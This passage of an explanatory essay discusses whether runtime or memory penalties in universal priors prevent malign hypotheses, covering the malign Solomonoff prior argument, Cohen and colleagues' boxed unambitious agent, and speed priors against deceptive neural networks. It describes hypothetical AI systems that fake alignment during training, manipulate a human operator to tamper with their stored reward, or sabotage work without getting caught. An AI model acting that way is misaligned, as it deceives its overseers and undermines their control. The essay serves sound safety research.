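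They recorded a length-only weight and a time-penalised weight. The length-only weight is 2^(−length), as in M, with program lengths of up to 37 bits. The time-penalised weight also counts the bits needed to write the runtime in a standard code. A runtime of 1,024 steps adds 17 bits, compared with ten under S_Kt.

The study then tested language models on two kinds of task. In the induction tasks, a model received up to eight examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs and had to predict the output for a new input. In the continuation tasks, it received the beginning of a program's output and had to predict whether a zero, a one or the end would come next. The 105 test runs included small open models as well as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. In 81 of the runs, covering 46 models, the researchers could see the probabilities the model assigned.

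The score measures how closely these probabilities match the exact predictions. A perfect match scores 1, the worst possible predictor scores 0, and a predictor that outputs zero, one or end at random scores 0.5. In 78 of the 81 runs, the model scored below 0.5. Yet some models answered as many as 92% of the induction questions correctly after eight examples. The average was 62%, while the exact predictor got 98% right after four examples. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but their probabilities were not detectably closer to the exact ones.

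A model that predicts well can still score low on this test. The prompt included no description of the machine or the prior, only the fact that a fixed program had produced the data. Ozelim and Zenil had also selected continuation tasks with a larger share of long and complex outputs than the prior would produce. On these tasks, the exact predictor's average loss was 2.65 bits per symbol, worse than the 1.59 bits of random typing, and 39 of 80 runs did better than the exact predictor.

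Predicting when the output would end accounted for 89% of the mismatch on the continuation tasks. When the researchers counted only zeros and ones, 69 of 80 runs were still further from the exact predictions than random guessing was. The models' scores were similar to those of simple formulas that count how often each bit has appeared. So the models don't seem to expect short bit strings to come from this machine's programs, but this doesn't show how well they can reason. The models whose probabilities were visible also ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning.

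The main scores used the time-penalised weights for both kinds of task. The paper's list of conventions gives length-only weights for induction, but those belong to a check in which Ozelim and Zenil rescored the 120 induction tasks using programs of up to 13 instructions instead of six. The two sets of predictions differed by an average of 0.028 bits on a scale from zero to one, and they agreed on the most likely answer 98% of the time. Of the 80 runs that completed both kinds of task, 77 scored below 0.5 overall with either set.

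Because of this agreement, we can't tell from the study whether language models favour fast programs. The limit of 1,024 steps keeps the runtime penalty small, and in 63% of the induction cases the examples left only one possible answer, so the weights made no difference. A better test would use tasks in which a short, slow program and a longer, faster one both fit all the examples but predict different answers.

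## Does a computation penalty keep manipulative hypotheses out of a world model?

A runtime penalty as mild as S_Kt's probably doesn't keep manipulative hypotheses out of a world model. It adds only one bit for each doubling of runtime, and a manipulative hypothesis may be shorter than the non-manipulative ones by far more bits than the penalty adds. A much steeper penalty might work, but steep penalties also favour programs that memorise. A theorem covers an agent that penalises memory use instead, but it depends on an unproved assumption about how much memory manipulative hypotheses need.

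### Reasoners inside short programs

In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that M may be malign because some of the short programs that predict our data may contain simulated reasoners who predict well in order to influence us. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument step by step.

M does not penalise runtime, so a very short program can simulate a universe for as long as intelligent life takes to evolve there. Xu estimates that it takes about 16 bytes in total to encode the rules of the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to life, and an instruction to print one cell's state at regular intervals. Xu's plausible range for such a universe is 10 to 1,000 bytes.

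The inhabitants may work out that a short program runs their universe and prints the states of a particular cell. If they gain control of that cell, they control the program's predictions. They could then look for universes in which someone uses M to make an important decision, and set the cell's states to match what that person observes. The program predicts the person's data correctly, so it keeps its weight. When the person is about to decide, the inhabitants change the output to push them towards what the inhabitants want.

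Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then turns manipulative needs no extra code for the change, because the inhabitants of the world it simulates decide on it as a consequence of the same simple physics. This answers the objection that such a program must be longer than one that only predicts correctly.

Such a program would be shorter than one that simulates our universe directly, probably because the direct simulation has to specify where in the universe the data come from. Picking out one cubic metre and one second from the history of the observable universe takes about 326 bits if all are equally likely. The inhabitants consider only places where someone is making an important decision with M. If there are a billion of those, choosing one takes about 30 bits.

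The inhabitants still have to consider our laws of physics, so assume those take the same number of bits in both cases. If the universe takes 16 bytes, the malign program needs another 128 + 30 = 158 bits and the honest one needs another 326, so the malign program is 168 bits shorter. If the universe takes 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits), the honest program is shorter by about 7,700 bits. Xu's range is therefore too wide to show which program is shorter.

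### Reaching a fast model by doing science

A runtime penalty seems to help because a malign program must compute a lot before its first useful prediction. It has to simulate a universe in which life evolves, takes control, understands its own physics and simulates other universes. Xu thinks the penalty might therefore let other programs outweigh malign ones, although a malign program whose universe has very fast inhabitants could still outweigh the rest.

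If the whole process takes 2^400 steps, S_Kt subtracts 400 bits, more than the malign program's lead of 168 bits. But an exact simulation of our universe might take just as many steps, and then the two penalties cancel. An honest hypothesis benefits from the penalty only if it is a fast approximation, and fast approximations often take many more bits to describe than the exact laws.

Christiano and Wei Dai, a computer scientist, argued this point in an online exchange with Michael Cohen, who defended speed priors. Suppose the exact laws of physics take n bits and a good fast approximation takes N bits, where N is much larger than n. A program that contains the approximation must be about N bits long. But a program of about n bits can simulate reasoners who discover the laws, derive the approximation from them and predict with it. Christiano and Dai expected hypotheses that "do science" in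 this way to dominate the speed prior, and the reasoners they simulate may have goals of their own.

Suppose n is 1,000, N is a million, and the approximation runs for 2^40 steps while the reasoners run for 2^300. The total penalty under S_Kt is then 1,000,040 bits for the approximation and 1,300 for the reasoners. The approximation would have the lower penalty only if each doubling of runtime added more than about 3,840 bits instead of one.

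Cohen answered that the comparison was unfair because the reasoners have seen evidence about physics, whereas a prior is set before any evidence. An agent that starts with a speed prior updates on evidence, and its later beliefs will favour good approximations too. Christiano replied that the reasoners do more than update. They can judge an approximation by how closely it matches the laws they have inferred, without first testing it on the data. A speed prior can do this only through a hypothesis that contains such reasoning.

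Cohen then suggested that the reasoning needn't involve anyone with goals, since a short program could take the exact laws and search mechanically for the best fast approximation. Christiano pointed out that an exhaustive search would be so slow that a speed prior would give it almost no weight, and asked for a search procedure that no simulated reasoner could match in both length and speed. Cohen had no specific algorithm, but noted that many powerful algorithms people use have short descriptions.

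I find Cohen's suggestion plausible, since numerical methods and heuristic searches work well without having goals of their own. But people set up the problems for them, and nobody has shown that an equally short program could do the rest of the science.

Christiano thought the only good arguments for safety applied to priors that penalise runtime and not length at all, because those could rule out all reasoning. The penalty has to be steeper for a universe whose physics takes more computation. Christiano left open whether a penalty on circuit size would be enough, since everything that doesn't depend on the particular input can be built into a circuit in advance.

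### A boxed agent with a memory penalty

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) penalise memory instead of time. They aim to design an agent with no reason to seek power in the outside world. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in observations and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps. It cares only about reward in the current episode, so anything it causes outside comes too late to help it.

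This works only if the agent believes that outside events come too late to affect its reward. Under one hypothesis, the reward is whatever the operator types in, while under another it is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding for that episode. Both fit the data equally well if nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent that believes the second has a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the stored number.

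Cohen and colleagues want the prior to favour the first hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a Turing machine that works in two phases. Between episodes, it can use an unlimited tape to update its picture of the outside world. During an episode, when it predicts observations and rewards, it can use only a short tape of ℓ cells. Its prior weight is proportional to

β^ℓ,

where β is a number between zero and one. With β = 1/2, each extra cell subtracts one bit, and with β = 1/1,024 it subtracts ten.

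Nothing can leave the room during an episode, so a hypothesis can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. The tampering hypothesis can't, because to predict the reward it has to compute during the episode how the agent's messages will affect the outside world. This should take extra cells.

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) fully specify the prior. A machine could avoid the penalty by storing information in its internal states instead of on the tape, so they add the base-2 logarithm of the number of states to ℓ. They also divide the weight for each number of states among all the machines with that many states, which favours simple machines.

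### The theorem and its assumption

Cohen and colleagues call a hypothesis benign if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode have caused. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that any hypothesis that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true environment does. The theorem of eventual benignity then states that

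P(from some episode on, the agent's top hypothesis is always benign) → 1 as β → 0.

The top hypothesis matters because the agent plans with the single most probable one instead of averaging over them all.

The proof combines three claims. First, the top hypothesis eventually becomes and stays accurate about the results of the actions the agent takes. This follows from an earlier theorem of Hutter's, provided the true environment is among the hypotheses. Second, by assumption, an accurate hypothesis that isn't benign needs more memory than the true environment. Third, for small β, the top hypothesis eventually needs no more memory than the true environment. Together, these imply that for small β the top hypothesis is eventually benign.

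To prove the third fact, Cohen and colleagues treat all hypotheses that need more memory than the true environment as a single combined hypothesis. The probability that its likelihood keeps returning to at least c times that of the true environment is at most 1/c. Reducing β shrinks the combined hypothesis's prior weight. Once the true environment starts with more than 1,000 times as much weight, the chance that a hypothesis needing more memory keeps returning to the top is less than one in a thousand.

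Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions, and that it asks for the mentor's help less and less often. Like AIXI, the agent takes far too much computation to build.

The guarantee fails if the assumption is false. If the tampering hypothesis needs as much memory as the true environment, the penalty doesn't count against it. If it needs less, a smaller β makes the agent more likely to choose it over the true environment. The agent might then try to manipulate the operator to change the stored reward.

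The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of environments for testing learning agents. Among agents with above-median scores, those in larger environments used more memory. This supports the idea that modelling a larger system takes more memory, but none of those agents had to choose between hypotheses like the two about the reward.

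Simulated reasoners are a particular problem for the assumption because the penalty covers only memory used during an episode. Between episodes, a hypothesis could simulate a civilisation on the unlimited tape and copy compact instructions onto the short tape. The simulation would incur no memory penalty, so the theorem would exclude this hypothesis only if the instructions needed more memory than an honest description of the room.

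Choosing a very small β also delays learning. If the true environment needs 10,000 more cells than a crude model of the room, β = 1/1,024 puts the true environment 100,000 bits behind, and the agent won't adopt it until its better predictions have made up the difference. The theorem doesn't cover this period. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knows enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans.

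### Could the reasoners know what to predict?

Even for M, the argument needs reasoners who can work out how someone else will use the prior. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, nostalgebraist (2024) doubts that they can. Reasoners inside a program can influence M, but they can't compute it or simulate anyone who does, so they can't predict how it will be used. They can simulate people who use a practical method of prediction, such as a speed prior, but they can't influence that method because it favours fast programs and gives hardly any weight to a program that simulates a universe.

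A second difficulty is that the reasoners would be simulating a world that contains a simulation of them. Every level includes irrelevant things, such as distant galaxies, so the simulated reasoners always lag behind the ones simulating them. By the time the reasoners see which of their outputs someone has read, they have already produced it. They might instead guess what the user will do without simulating it, but they would have to guess what happens in another world over a very long time.

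A commenter on nostalgebraist's post replied that one can often influence a process without being able to run it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals of trustworthiness the government will look for without building a copy of it. The commenter agreed that a prediction method that used its computation perfectly would be safe, because no program inside it could predict more efficiently than the method itself. Real methods use their computation imperfectly, so a malign program inside one could predict more efficiently than the method does.

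nostalgebraist answered that approximating M may change the problem completely instead of adding a small error. If the reasoners use an approximation of M, the programs inside that approximation must use a cruder one, and so on. Nobody has worked out where this series leads.

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, was sceptical at first but came to take the argument more seriously, because M has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Under M, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so data from a decision-maker's sensors are surprising. Simulators who care only about decision-makers would explain such data, whereas an honest hypothesis that singled out decision-makers would need code to recognise them.

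Wyeth adds that the simulators' universe has to be simple and has to produce intelligent life fairly early, because a very late moment may take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants need a great deal of computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes. They may also have to coordinate with other would-be manipulators, since opposing influences might cancel out. Each time an important moment passes without interference, the hypothesis that they will interfere loses weight. Wyeth's best guess is that M probably isn't malign in practice.

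### Why prediction guarantees don't settle it

A commenter on Wyeth's post prefers hard limits on length and runtime because they keep the usual kind of guarantee. Under that guarantee, the total extra loss compared with any predictor within the limits is at most roughly that predictor's complexity in bits.

Another commenter pointed out that a malign program can satisfy the same bound. The bound limits the total error but not when the errors happen. If it allows 500 bits of extra loss, a program can predict perfectly for years and then assign a probability of one in a million to what happens next. That mistake adds only about 20 bits to its loss, but it may come at the decision that matters most. The guarantee for S_Kt has the same gap because it also limits only the total loss.

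The hard limit on runtime also excludes an exact simulation of our universe, so the program with the most weight must predict in some other way. The second commenter worries that this program might be a more efficient learner with goals of its own.

The attack may not require long simulations. In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the attack also threatens speed priors and neural networks. Kosoy names three conditions: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out what kinds of civilisation would run simulations. An agent that meets all three could conclude that it is probably in a simulation and do what it thinks the simulators want, without simulating them. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*,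 similarly argues that the problem doesn't depend much on M.

If Kosoy is right, a runtime penalty addresses only one version of the problem. A fast program can contain a general argument about simulators, just as a physicist can draw conclusions about stars without simulating one. But the argument would still have to be correct about which simulators exist and what they want, and nostalgebraist's doubts apply there too.

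### Deceptive neural networks

Some AI safety researchers have made a similar claim about trained neural networks. A deceptive model, in their sense, has acquired a goal other than the intended one and behaves well during training so that training won't change that goal. This takes extra reasoning, so a penalty on computation might favour honest models.

In *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, Shavit compares three kinds of program:

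| Program | What it stores | Extra work on each task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | the intended goal | none |
| Simple deceptive | a simpler goal of its own | works out that it should pursue the intended goal for now, and what that goal is |
| Fast deceptive | both goals | checks whether training is over |

The fast deceptive program is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one, so the prior favours the honest one. The simple deceptive program is shorter than the honest one but slower, so which one the prior favours depends on how it weighs time against length. Shavit thinks storing a fact is usually more efficient than working it out again each time. He suggests training with very little computation per action and adding more only until the model performs well. The honest program should then succeed first, because the simple deceptive one needs more time to reach the same answers.

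S_Kt would penalise computation far too weakly for this purpose. Suppose storing the intended goal takes 200 extra bits and the deceptive reasoning doubles the runtime. S_Kt then favours the deceptive program by 199 bits. A penalty of one bit per step favours the honest program if the deceptive reasoning takes more than 200 steps.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith roughly estimates that if a large network performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence and uses ten of them to decide to play along with training, deception takes about 0.1% of its computation. Storing a more complicated goal might take at most a millionth of its parameters, or 0.0001%. Carlsmith therefore guesses that the extra computation for deception matters more than the parameters saved by a simpler goal, but warns that both effects may be too small to influence training. The comparison also depends on measuring both as percentages.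 Under S_Kt, 0.1% more computation adds about 0.0014 bits, while a millionth of a trillion parameters is a million parameters.

The reasoning may take much more than ten steps if the model must also check for a safe opportunity to stop cooperating, or to sabotage its work without getting caught. Better human monitoring would make both harder. But a model with a memory could store its decision to pretend to cooperate. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger points out that the penalty would then apply only to the time spent looking up the decision, and Shavit agrees that memory carried over between tasks could remove the penalty's effect. Shavit's argument also doesn't cover a model that picks up a wrong goal early in training and later protects it.

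### The fastest search may not find the fastest program

Christiano (2018) asked in *Open question* whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a hidden optimiser with its own goals. Removing the optimiser should make the circuit smaller, which suggests that the smallest circuit would not contain one. But if the optimiser is disguised well enough, no efficient procedure can find the smaller circuit, so most of the obvious ways to prove that minimal circuits are safe do not work.

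*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that they may be. A circuit that has to solve many different problems may do best by learning a new program for each one. The quickest way to learn is to take the first program that works, which is more likely to be simple than fast. The runtime penalty applies to the whole circuit, so it doesn't make the circuit search for fast programs. If simple programs tend to be deceptive, the circuit may end up running a deceptive one.

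The formal argument assumes a set of tasks for which the smallest good circuit learns in this way and, on at least one task, learns a deceptive program. Hubinger combines the tasks into a single large task that begins in one of them at random. The smallest good circuit for the combined task is the same as before, so it is also sometimes deceptive. A commenter observed that the proof works for any property in place of deception and doesn't use the fact that the circuit searches. The argument therefore depends entirely on the assumption that such a set of tasks exists.

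Another commenter doubted the premise, because a circuit that already contained the results of learning would be faster than one that had to learn them. Hubinger replied that this isn't true when there are too many possible problems. For example, a circuit that has to find the lowest point of any convex function it might receive would do better to follow the slope downhill than to store every answer. This is a convincing argument for search, but the search in the example involves no deception. Hubinger once hoped that a prior over circuits might prevent deception, but by 2024 had concluded that it wouldn't.

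Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope consider results about M, speed priors and circuit priors irrelevant to ordinary training. Such training adjusts the parameters of a network whose structure, size and runtime are fixed, so it doesn't choose between short and long programs or between fast and slow ones. Hubinger replied that one can easily restrict the analysis to algorithms of a fixed size.

Belrose and Pope are right that a network of fixed size gets no reward for finishing early. Extra reasoning can still hurt its performance by taking up steps the network could have used for the task, and Carlsmith tries to estimate this effect. Belrose and Pope's objection is also weaker for a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the length of that reasoning varies and a developer can train the model to keep it short.
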